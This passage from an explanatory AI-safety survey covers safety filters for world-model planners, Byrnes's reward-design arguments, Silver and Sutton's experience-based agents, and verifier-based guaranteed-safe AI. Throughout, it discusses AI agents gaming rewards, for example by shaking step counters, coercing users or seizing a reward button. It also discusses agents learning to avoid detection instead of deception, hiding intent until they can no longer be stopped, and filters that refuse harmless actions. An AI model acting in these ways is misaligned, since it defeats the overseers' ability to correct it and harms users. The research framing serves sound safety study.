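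With these thresholds, both systems spilled rice in 14% of 50 new trials with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the system with touch allowed 60% of the pours and the camera-only system allowed 18%. Calibration made the camera-only system about as safe as the other one, but since it added no information about the bottle, it did so only by making the system refuse most harmless pours.

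### When the world model drops the hazard

A hazard can also be visible in the camera image but missing from the latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, placed a block at random in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball. They trained a JEPA world model on images from the maze, then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. In each pair, the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

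The world model gave the two scenes of a pair almost identical latent states. A filter using these states made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the push in 484 and allowing it in 116. No classifier could have done better with this input, because the encoder had already discarded the difference between the scenes.

The researchers compared this filter with two alternatives. One used a world model also trained to predict the safety labels. The other used a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. They calibrated all three to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

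| Source of the filter's latent state | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| A separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The first filter meets its 2% target but still accepts 15.3% of the actions that would hit the block. Most hazards in the maze are walls, which the filter handles well enough to bring down its average error rate. A calibrated error rate applies to all the hazards in the calibration data taken together, so the rate for one rare kind can be much higher.

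These results bear on LeCun's design because its guardrails score the same latent states that the planner uses. JEPA is meant to leave out what it can't predict, but this block never moves, so it should be easy to predict. Apparently an encoder can learn to predict its own next latent state quite well without representing everything that matters for safety. A separate encoder for the guardrails would help. In the maze, the planner reached 39% of the goals when the filter used the planner's own latent states, and 72% when the filter had its own encoder, as many as with no filter. But that filter checks only one short action at a time. To score a longer plan, LeCun's agent would also need a world model that predicts the safety encoder's output at each later step.

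### Allowing for prediction errors

Even if the latent state contains the hazard, the world model may predict it wrongly. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking constraints in physical space. Its system parks simulated vehicles using overhead images and LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model that LeCun helped develop. One added network translates predicted latent states into the vehicle's future positions and headings, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The system can then use ordinary geometry to check whether the vehicle would hit something, leave the permitted area or, if it has a trailer, jackknife.

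Conformal prediction determines how much room to leave for errors in the predicted motion:

1. The researchers set aside 1,000 recorded trajectories that they had not used for training. For each one, they have the model predict the vehicle's path from the recorded actions.
2. At every step, they compare the predicted position and heading with the real ones. They divide each error by the largest error of that type at that step in the training data, so that errors in metres and in degrees are comparable.
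3. Each trajectory's score is its largest scaled error at any step.
4. They sort the 1,000 scores and take the 951st smallest, which leaves about 5% above it.
5. Multiplying this score by the scale for each step gives the width of a tube around any newly predicted path.
6. The shield accepts a plan only if every position in the tube satisfies the constraints and the vehicle could still stop safely at the end.

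If the new trajectory is exchangeable with the 1,000 recorded ones, there is at least a 95% probability that the vehicle's real path stays inside the tube at every step. Exchangeable roughly means that the new trajectory comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, so nothing distinguishes it as the new one.

The shield checks a plan one block of actions at a time. It keeps the longest opening part from which the vehicle can still brake to a safe stop, and replaces the rest with braking. It does this for every plan the planner samples and again for the final plan, which is a weighted average of the samples. The average of two safe plans may be unsafe, for example if one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right.

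The researchers ran 96 trials in each of three settings: a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. The vehicle parked successfully in 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0% of the trials, respectively, and broke no constraints in any of the 288. With the shield turned off, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. With the shield on but no tube around the predicted path, some trials in the first two settings were unsafe. The tube matters most for the trailer, because a small error in its angle to the tractor can cause a large error in the position of its far end.

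The 288 trials are good evidence, but if they are independent, a true violation rate of up to about 1% could have produced the same result.

One of the comparison systems is closer to the weighted sum in LeCun's 2022 paper. It predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle from the latent state and adds a large penalty to any plan for which this distance is negative. It was unsafe in 36.5% of the car trials, 41.7% of the tractor-trailer trials and 12.5% of the photorealistic ones. A large penalty is therefore not enough if the quantity it depends on is often wrong. The comparison doesn't show that penalties are always worse than constraints, because this system also relied on a learned estimate of distance, while the full system used geometry.

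Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, keep the constraint in latent space, which would suit hazards that are hard to describe geometrically. They calibrate both the safety classifier and the error in each predicted latent state. Their planner computes how errors could accumulate over a plan and how the controller would correct them. It accepts the plan only if every possible state is on the safe side of the classifier's threshold. The planner must also stay within the region of latent space that the calibration data cover.

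The simulated tests used an arm with a limit on one joint, a gripper that had to stay below 9 cm while carrying a cube, and two arms moving a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot kept to the constraint.

| Planner | Joint limit | Height limit | Rope and obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Least-restrictive filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
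| Constraint on the predicted path only | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| The same, kept within familiar states | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Full method, with room for errors | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Keeping the planner within familiar states made little difference by itself here. Byrnes found this remedy promising but unworkable in its simple versions. Most of the improvement came from leaving room for errors. The researchers also tried their planner on real robot arms with a rope, but without a safety constraint, so the safety results come only from simulation.

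### The limits of the guarantee

The 95% guarantee applies to one plan drawn from the same mix as the calibration data. As Kim, Yuceel and colleagues point out, it does not hold for all the candidate plans the planner examines at once. For the tractor and trailer, the planner samples 640 plans in each of six rounds, or 3,840 in total. Even if the 5% error rate applied to each plan separately, about 190 could leave their tubes.

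This matters more because the planner doesn't choose among the plans at random. It searches for the best predicted result, which tends to pick out the model's mistakes, as Byrnes warned about the critic, so the chosen plan may be more likely than average to leave its tube. The guarantee therefore needs the further assumption that the chosen plan is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, which came from recorded driving and not from this planner's choices. The filters in the maze have a similar weakness, since Mootz and colleagues calibrated them on random actions and left the extension to a planner's proposals for later work. A later section covers the more general problem of search that exploits errors in an objective.

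The parking guarantee has other gaps. It covers errors in the predicted motion but not in the map of unsafe areas, and it assumes that obstacles don't move while the plan runs. It applies only at the end of each 0.2-second block of actions. It also requires the vehicle to carry out the whole plan without replanning, but in the trials the vehicle replanned after every block.

Cao and Bansal (2026) note in *When World Models Lie* that a filter can also undermine its own calibration, because once it starts overriding actions, the robot may make recovery manoeuvres that were absent from the calibration data. They also show that a world model can be wrong without any internal sign of it. In one simulation, a car drove onto a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. An earlier method checks for unreliable predictions by measuring whether several learned predictors disagree,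 but they all made much the same mistake, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the next observation. When recent errors have been large, it considers a wider range of latent states around the next prediction and acts on the worst of them. In the simulation, it steered the car away in time. They also tested it on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the camera images arrived late, the filter saved about twice as many failing throws as the best earlier method. But it can respond only after the model has started to make errors, which may be too late if the first error leads straight to an accident. For this reason, Cao and Bansal claim no formal safety guarantee.

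### Safety without stalling

Some safety filters block so many actions that the robot is safe but nearly useless. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm try to pick up an open bag of sweets. Without a filter, the arm spilled sweets in 62% of 60 trials and picked up the bag safely in the other 38%. A least-restrictive filter prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm stalled in the remaining trials.

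A control barrier function is a gentler alternative. It limits how much of the remaining safety margin the robot can use in one step. If the limit is 15%, the robot can approach the edge of the safe region but must slow down as it gets nearer. The filter samples thousands of actions and, from those that respect the limit, picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

This needs a safety score that changes gradually, and a classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels typically doesn't provide one. Its output stays nearly constant and then jumps at the boundary, so almost all actions look equally safe until it is too late for a small correction. Nakamura and colleagues penalise steep changes in the score during training, which requires no extra labels. They also train the critic on actions from the policy that does the task, because a critic trained only on very cautious actions is unreliable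 on other actions. With both changes, the arm picked up the bag safely in 80% of trials and still spilled nothing. Without the smoother score, the success rate fell back to 38%.

A score of this kind would also suit LeCun's planner, which works best when it can calculate how a small change in an action affects the cost. But the result has no formal guarantee, because the latent states, the dynamics and the critic are all learned.

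### Distances in latent space

Many planners based on JEPA measure progress by the distance between a predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image. In *DotWall*, a simulated task in which a ball must pass through a doorway to reach a goal in another room, this measure is often misleading because the ball may look close to the goal when a wall is in between. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, found that a planner using the raw distance reached the goal in 54% of 50 cases. They then trained a small network to adjust the latent states before measuring the distance, using the order of observations in earlier attempts as evidence of progress. The success rate rose to 98% with the same world model and planner settings.

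Most of the improvement came from cases where the ball started in the other room. Successes in those cases rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In a second maze, the overall success rate rose from 82% to 96%.

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, explain that raw latent distance is unreliable because it is a by-product of learning to predict, and nothing in the training makes it measure progress. Their own learned measure works well for navigation but isn't best for tasks that involve pushing or gripping objects. For those, they use it to help train the latent states, then go back to ordinary latent distance. Lin and Zhao (2026), in *CARE-WM*, separate this problem from prediction errors, which accumulate as the model feeds its own predictions back into itself. Either problem can make a planner fail, and a perfect world model would fix only the prediction errors.

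These experiments concern the cost for reaching a goal, not a safety cost, but a guardrail could fail in the same way. If engineers wrote "keep the knife far from people" as a distance between latent states, the guardrail might respond to how similar two scenes look instead of how many centimetres separate the blade from a hand. It would be better to convert the latent state into physical quantities first, as the parking system does, or to train the guardrail on the hazard itself.

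Guardrails can also look only a limited distance ahead. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) starts from a world model whose planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and attributes the drop to the objective rather than the predictions. In the parking study, planning with raw latent distance succeeded in nearly every trial when the goal was about a metre away, but in at most 21% of trials at four metres. LeCun's agent would have to rely on its critic to account for harms beyond the planning horizon.

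### From spills to deception

LeCun's knife rule is fairly close to what these researchers tested. They had robots avoid spills, overheating, collisions and forbidden positions, mostly over seconds or minutes, but none of the tests put a moving person in the robot's way.

A guardrail such as "do not deceive" is much further off. A researcher can label a spill by counting grains of rice and overheating from an infrared image. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will come to believe. The same sentence, in the same scene, can be an honest mistake or a lie. Unless the latent state captures this difference, a classifier must treat the two cases alike, as the filter in the maze did with its pairs of scenes. An infrared camera could supply the missing temperature of the wax, but no comparable sensor exists for an intention to deceive.

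Calibration would also be harder. The rice researchers could collect 50 real spills because every spill was visible afterwards. People can label only the deceptions they discover, so the calibration data would leave out the most successful ones. A threshold based on that data might catch most clumsy lies and still let through most of the skilful ones, much as the 2% error rate in the maze hid a 15.3% error rate for the block. Worse, a system trained to avoid whatever people label as deception could learn to avoid detection, as the simulated vehicle learned to stay where its damage didn't show.

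A filter also needs a safe action to fall back on. A robot can brake, hold still or lift the pan. An agent that is about to mislead someone could say nothing, but if the person is relying on it for a warning, silence may mislead them just as badly.

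## Can hand-coded drives serve as the objective of a brain-like system?

Many people won't lie even when nobody could find out, although no sensor detects an intention to deceive. Byrnes traces this restraint to innate drives, and hopes that engineers building a brain-like system could write similar drives as code that people could read and edit. But the drives would form a reward function, so an edit would affect the agent's plans only after further learning.

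### The two subsystems

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch. This part, the learning subsystem, includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience, like those of a neural network whose weights start at random. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, and the genome specifies its circuits in detail.

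*Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the next chapter in the same series, compares the steering subsystem to the part of a company's tax software that lists which form each state requires, since it is a large collection of specific rules. When an animal is undernourished, for example, the rules make it feel hungry, start rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduce fertility and sensitivity to pain. Some rules bypass learning. In a mouse's brainstem, a circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, often a bird, connects directly to a circuit for running away.

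The genome could not have used the visual cortex as the bird detector, because the cortex learns its own patterns from what the eyes send it, and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent birds. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own, cruder senses. For the same reason, evolution could not build a drive that refers directly to debt or popularity. A wish to get out of debt is a learned goal, and drives are only one of the things that shaped it.

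### One learning cycle

Byrnes proposes that a set of learned predictors, called thought assessors, links the two subsystems. Each one predicts a single steering signal, such as the one for goosebumps or the one for crying. One assessor predicts valence, meaning how good or bad a thought is overall, and corresponds to the critic in an AI system. Byrnes estimates that there are perhaps hundreds to thousands of assessors, according to Adam Marblestone's article on the theory in the magazine Asterisk.

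Suppose that someone passes a bakery. In simplified form, the cycle goes like this:

1. The cortex proposes a thought: "I'll go in and buy that cake."
2. The assessors predict the signals that will follow, including salivation and a valence of, say, +6.
3. The steering subsystem computes the actual signals. If its own senses provide no evidence about the cake, it adopts the assessors' predictions. If they do, it overrides the predictions.
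4. A positive valence keeps the thought in mind and leads to action. A negative one makes the cortex drop the thought and try another.
5. The person eats the cake, which is stale, and the steering subsystem sets the valence to +2. The learning rule moves the assessor part of the way from its prediction to the actual value. If it moves halfway, the prediction for a similar cake will be +4.

The assessors also allow crude drives to respond to sophisticated ideas. In Marblestone's example, someone makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist and feels ashamed. Nothing in the steering subsystem represents scientists or admiration. But an assessor has learned from many earlier, simpler situations which patterns in the cortex tend to precede the signal for shame, and it responds to the pattern in this situation too.

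### How strong is the neuroscience?

Some of the best evidence comes from counting types of brain cell. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) explains that recent atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to be exceptionally varied, with one estimate of up to 1,000 types. Zeng, one of the atlas researchers, told The Scientist that the team had assumed the other regions would resemble the cortex.

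We would expect this if evolution enlarged a general-purpose learner by copying its parts but had to build a new circuit for every innate behaviour. However, many of these circuits may have little to do with reward. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain, so only the cell counts independently support his theory.

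Stimulation experiments provide more direct evidence. Activating particular groups of cells in rodents' steering regions can produce thirst, itching, nausea or something like loneliness. In a few human patients, stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. Drives in these regions therefore seem to include social ones.

Some evidence also supports multiple assessors. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older tutor's song, which the bird has memorised, so the reward depends on something learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate instead of practising, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

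Other parts of the theory are in dispute. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, hold that the cortex contains innate modules, and others think evolution "pretrained" it. Byrnes acknowledges this opposition in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently. Puberty or a change in social rank can alter the strength of the steering subsystem's drives, so that subsystem isn't entirely fixed. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, thinks testing the details would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

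Engineers could build a two-part system even if Byrnes is wrong about the cortex. The dispute matters more for his hope of copying human kindness, because engineers would have to know which circuits produce it. Byrnes is surely right that a learning algorithm alone would not produce kindness. If programmers set the reward in MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever and never develop an interest in justice.

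### Why editing a reward does not edit a motive

The delivery robot from the first section shows the difference. When its designers changed the utility of a broken vase from 10 to −10, it took the corridor on the next trip. Now suppose that the robot is brain-like and has learned values of 10 for the short cut and 7.6 for the corridor. The designers make the same change in its reward function. On the next trip, it still takes the short cut, because it chooses by the learned values, and these haven't changed. Only when it breaks a vase does it receive −10. If each experience moves a learned value a fifth of the way towards the reward received, the short cut is now worth

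10 + 0.2 × (−10 − 10) = 6

and the robot switches to the corridor. It had to break a vase to acquire the motive that its designers thought they had written.

The robot may also have learned a different goal. If it relies on its camera to detect broken vases, the same experience fits both "avoid breaking vases" and "avoid breaking vases on camera". Later training can favour the second, since breakages off camera aren't penalised. Byrnes makes the same point about deception in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, where he argues that a negative reward for lying is in practice a negative reward for getting caught lying.

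Byrnes therefore separates designing a reward function from designing a motivation. When a reader of *Reward Function Design* (2025), his "starter pack" for the subject, recommended a proposal for goals that would let people shut an agent down, Byrnes replied that it was mostly motivation design. Motivation design describes what the agent should want, usually in ordinary language or in mathematics that assumes we already know which part of the world model represents a person or a shutdown switch. Reward function design has to produce code that runs before the agent has learned any such concepts.

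Byrnes adds that if someone could fully express the ideal motivation in code, there would be little point in using it as a reward. Programmers could remove the reinforcement learning and give the code directly to the planner, an arrangement similar to LeCun's intrinsic cost, which scores predicted states itself. Brain-like designs need a reward function because nobody can yet write that motivation in code.

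A sufficiently intelligent agent would understand what its programmers had meant, but it wouldn't necessarily want the same thing. *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and explain that they had intended people to eat their own children. People would understand what the aliens had intended but refuse to be corrected.

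### Rewards for thoughts

Programmers could leave out human social drives and still build a capable agent. High-functioning sociopaths lack some of these drives and handle language and planning well. Byrnes expects developers to choose something like curiosity plus a drive to raise a company's bank balance, unless someone works out how social drives operate and persuades developers to include them.

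Almost every reward function in textbooks depends only on what the agent does or what happens in the world. Byrnes calls such functions behaviourist and believes that all of them would eventually lead a powerful agent to scheme, because they can't penalise misconduct that leaves no visible trace. He proposes rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. If a component could recognise a plan to deceive, it could trigger a penalty while the agent was still considering the plan.

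The component would need to read thoughts accurately, even though training could teach the agent to evade it. An agent can avoid the penalty by giving up deception or by thinking about deception in a form that the component doesn't recognise, and both changes improve its score. Byrnes concedes that many plans of this kind would fail, but he still sees them as the only hope because he thinks human social drives already work this way.

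Sympathy, for example, can make a person feel bad about a friend's suffering even when the friend is far away. Byrnes explains this with a simpler case, fear of spiders. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that the person knows is behind the sofa. If the reward function responded only to the detector, the person could feel better by closing their eyes and would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. In Byrnes's account, an assessor learns to predict the detector's response from the person's thoughts, and its prediction can itself trigger a real negative reward.

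For sympathy, the detectors respond to faces, voices and touch. While another person is present, the detectors train an assessor to recognise thoughts about people. When nobody is present, the assessor stops learning but still responds to those thoughts. So most people don't learn that it is fine to harm absent friends, even though doing so may bring no visible penalty. Byrnes would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever know, because the thought itself would be unpleasant.

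A sympathy drive would be meant to make an AI care about people's welfare whether or not anyone was watching. If the assessor learned the wrong boundary for whom to care about, the AI might feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans, and a test environment might not reveal this. When a reward depends on thoughts, an AI can also avoid negative reward by not thinking about what triggers it, as people do when they turn off upsetting news.

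The approval drive rewards a person for impressing someone they admire and, more faintly, for imagining that person's reaction. Byrnes suspects that some people imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day, and identifies the resulting feeling as pride. Pride rewards what someone is doing now rather than a later state of the world, so it gives them no direct reason to gather power or remove obstacles. A proud agent might follow a rule simply because it liked being the kind of agent that follows it.

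But the same drive also makes people want to impress a friend tomorrow, an ordinary goal that lying may serve. The effect also depends on whom the agent admires. Someone whose idols value cruelty can take pride in being cruel. Even with the right drives, programmers would have to set the strength of each, and Byrnes notes that people with nearly any human drive at an extreme tend to have serious psychological problems. He would not know where to begin guessing the right strengths without experiments.

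Pausing an assessor's learning, as in the account of sympathy, also has a drawback. If learning stops early, the agent's motives depend on what it happened to experience first, and it has to extend them to situations its training never covered. But letting learning continue indefinitely makes the motives fit the reward function too closely, including its mistakes. Byrnes thinks stopping all such learning at a set time is too crude, but has no general solution.

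### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose another design with an explicit reward function. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that training on human data can't take AI far beyond human knowledge, and that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. They think rewards should come from an action's measurable consequences instead of an expert's opinion of it. A health assistant could learn from the user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

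To make such an agent follow arbitrary instructions, they suggest a reward function that is itself adjustable. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, then select and combine the relevant signals. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum:

r = Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ

Each xᵢ is a signal such as steps taken or hours slept, and the weights wᵢ depend on the user's goal. The agent learns to increase r. At a higher level, a second process adjusts the weights to increase the user's reported satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a lot of autonomous learning.

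Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in this, because if an agent began to turn the world into paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward function before the agent got far. They also expect the time needed for physical experiments to slow any self-improvement. They admit that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene, that such agents might be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees with their general direction but criticizes them for never explaining how the reward function would settle a conflict between two signals.

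In his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes asks what would happen if the agent became very good at increasing these rewards. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise under threat of death. It could bribe the user's Spanish examiner. If satisfaction counts towards the reward, it could coerce the user into reporting satisfaction. Adjusting the weights on the rewards doesn't help if every available combination has a loophole like these.

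Programmers routinely fix this kind of problem by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects the method to keep working for years, and to make companies a lot of money, until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Such an agent has reason to behave well until the programmers can no longer stop it.

One reader answered that developers would have to solve much of the problem along the way. An agent that games its reward writes papers that look good and software that doesn't work, and the reader saw an early sign of this in cheating by two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. If such gaming limits what agents can do, companies will have to learn to specify goals better before they can build very capable agents.

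Byrnes responded with the example of a reward button. An owner tells the agent to earn a billion dollars, waits until the money is in the bank, checks how the agent earned it, and only then presses the button. The method needs an agent that can learn from rare rewards, but no clever metric. The method would be profitable until the agent could seize the button or threaten the owner's family. Byrnes doubts that it would produce sound research on AI safety, because experts have disagreed about the subject for years, so a wrong argument can evidently persuade some of them. The reader was more hopeful, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

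Another reader questioned whether reinforcement learning has to produce an agent that pursues reward so deliberately. It may instead produce a loose set of attractions and aversions, as it seems to in people. That would make the paint shaker less likely, but also make the agent's motives harder to infer from the reward function.

Silver and Sutton give no combination of signals that would remain safe under strong optimisation, and a capable agent could manipulate their main safeguard, user feedback. Their proposal is most plausible for agents too weak to do so. Byrnes's examples don't prove, however, that every combination is unsafe.

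### Will capable AI take this form?

This matters for AI safety only if developers build such systems. Byrnes, LeCun, Silver and Sutton all expect the field to return to reinforcement-learning agents. In January 2026, Byrnes estimated that superintelligent brain-like AI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, but added that it might come earlier or later than that. At least one company, Silver's, is already trying to build such a system. It is scaling up reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

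Byrnes mainly argues that language models lack something human brains have. A person can learn to drive in about a week, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers objected that the person brings years of experience with the physical world, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human abilities. A blind person couldn't learn to drive in a week either, and a better reward function wouldn't help. Byrnes also asks whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue over several years without human intervention. In January, he judged that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this.

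The gap has been narrowing. The evaluation group METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR put that length at about an hour and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. Byrnes has also argued that language models can't work things out far beyond what people already know, and the many open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 count against this. But building up a company over several years takes much longer than any task in METR's test.

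The two kinds of system may also converge. Reinforcement learning plays a growing part in training language models, and one reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* pointed out that some of the reward now comes from a second model, which judges answers against a written list of principles. People can read the list, but it influences the trained model only through learning, as a hand-coded drive would. Marblestone, by contrast, concludes that if language models need no further ingredients, Byrnes's theory would have little to offer AI safety.

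### The five conditions

Programmers could read and replace a brain-like system's rules for drives such as hunger or pain, but its motives would be harder to inspect because they are in the assessors and the world model. Engineers would at least know which signal each assessor predicts. Byrnes warns against relying on tools to interpret the rest, because there may be millions of learned concepts to examine, the concepts keep changing, and a company that stops to examine them may lose to one that doesn't.

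Hand-coded drives control the agent mostly indirectly. They act immediately when the steering subsystem overrides a prediction, but learned valence decides most plans. A hand-coded penalty for manipulation would therefore not stop the first manipulative plan unless the assessors had already learned to predict the penalty. Designers could build in a few reflexes that bypass learning, like a mouse's escape from birds, if a simple sensor could trigger them.

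Getting the code to refer to the right concepts is as difficult here as in LeCun's design, and for a similar reason, because the programmers must write the code before the system has developed those concepts. The assessors, which LeCun's design lacks, might solve this because they can connect a crude detector to a learned idea, but they don't guarantee that it will be the right idea.

The system can consider actions it never takes, so it meets part of the condition on counterfactuals. But an assessor gives a learned reaction to a thought, which need not equal the probability-weighted sum of utilities that some proposals require. To compare an action with doing nothing, programmers would have to add a more systematic way to run the world model and score the results.

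Hand-coded drives are poor at keeping an agent's motives stable. The motives can change with every new experience even if the code for the drives stays the same, and the agent may also try to change the drives themselves. Byrnes gives the example of people with an opioid addiction who take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the reward from opioids. Their reward function rewards opioid use, but this conflicts with their learned values, so they take the drug to change the reward.

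## What do world-model-plus-verifier schemes use in place of a utility function?

World-model-plus-verifier schemes use a safety specification in place of a utility function. People write the specification, and a verifier checks each plan, or the whole system, against it before the agent carries the plan out. A utility function would rank the plans, but the specification only separates permitted ones from forbidden ones. LeCun and Byrnes both hope to make an agent safe by shaping what it tries to achieve, whereas these schemes leave the agent's goals alone. A separate AI system produces the plans, and its own goals may be unreadable.

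### Specification, world model and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues grouped several such proposals under one name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a very capable system, because testers may miss something. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

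In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, the world model predicts how the AI system's outputs would affect the world, and the specification defines acceptable effects in the world model's terms. The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. They grade the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

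| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
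| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking terms such as "person" to physical states | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
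| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Full coverage in the limit, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

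Only verifiers at Levels 8 to 10 give the strong guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Designers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling its sensors strictly and its social surroundings loosely. LeCun's learned world model would be at Level 1.

### A certificate worked out by hand

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from self-driving cars to the screening of DNA orders, but don't produce a certificate (the evidence that a system meets its specification) for any of them. A small example with invented figures shows what a certificate looks like. The delivery robot has to cross a wet landing beside a staircase. It starts three steps from the stairs, and the door is ten steps from the stairs.

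1. The specification allows at most a 1 in 500 (0.2%) chance that the robot reaches the stairs during a crossing.
2. In the world model, each move towards the door succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the robot slides one step back.
3. An untrusted planner proposes to keep moving towards the door. It also supplies a certificate, V(d) = (1/9)^d, where d is the robot's distance from the stairs in steps.
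4. The verifier checks that V does not rise on average from any position between the stairs and the door: 0.9 × V(d+1) + 0.1 × V(d−1) = V(d) × (0.1 + 0.9) = V(d).
5. V equals 1 at the stairs and is never negative, so its average value at the end is at least the probability that the robot has reached the stairs. That average can't exceed the starting value, V(3) = 1/729, or about 0.14%.
6. Because 0.14% is below 0.2%, the verifier accepts the plan.

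Mathematicians call a function like V a supermartingale. This one can be checked with a line of algebra, though finding such a function may take ingenuity. For more complicated systems, a neural network can learn a certificate, which the verifier then checks.

The proof assumes that the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple correction: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. Suppose that ε is 1 in 10,000 and the robot stops after at most 20 moves. The model then has about a 0.2% chance of being wrong at some point during the crossing. Adding this to the 0.14% gives a total risk of 0.34%, which exceeds the original limit. Most of that risk comes from errors in the model, which a better proof wouldn't reduce.

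### Permission instead of preference

The planner might prefer a quicker route that starts one step from the stairs. V is 1/9 there, so the certificate guarantees only that the risk is at most 11%. The verifier rejects the route however urgent the delivery is. The kitchen robot's hard constraint worked the same way, but it was part of the robot's planning, whereas the verifier's constraint is outside the planner. The verifier also rejects a safe plan if nobody can find a proof for it.

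A specification can express conditions that reward functions usually can't, such as rules about the order of events or about what would have happened otherwise, but it can't contain an unbounded score. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the system gains nothing by going further. A robot that meets the 0.2% limit has no reason to lock the building to further reduce the risk to people on the stairs, whereas a utility maximiser with a penalty for accidents might.

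The framework doesn't depend on how developers built the planner, which could be a language model. This is a practical advantage over LeCun's and Byrnes's designs, because developers could use today's most capable systems without waiting for a new architecture.

The older safety proposals would need a different form, because the planner may have no utility function to edit. Some translate easily into conditions on plans. For example, an impact penalty could become a limit on how much a plan raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A shutdown term could become a rule that every plan must leave the off switch working. Designers wouldn't have to balance the payoffs for pressing and not pressing the switch, because the verifier doesn't compare them.

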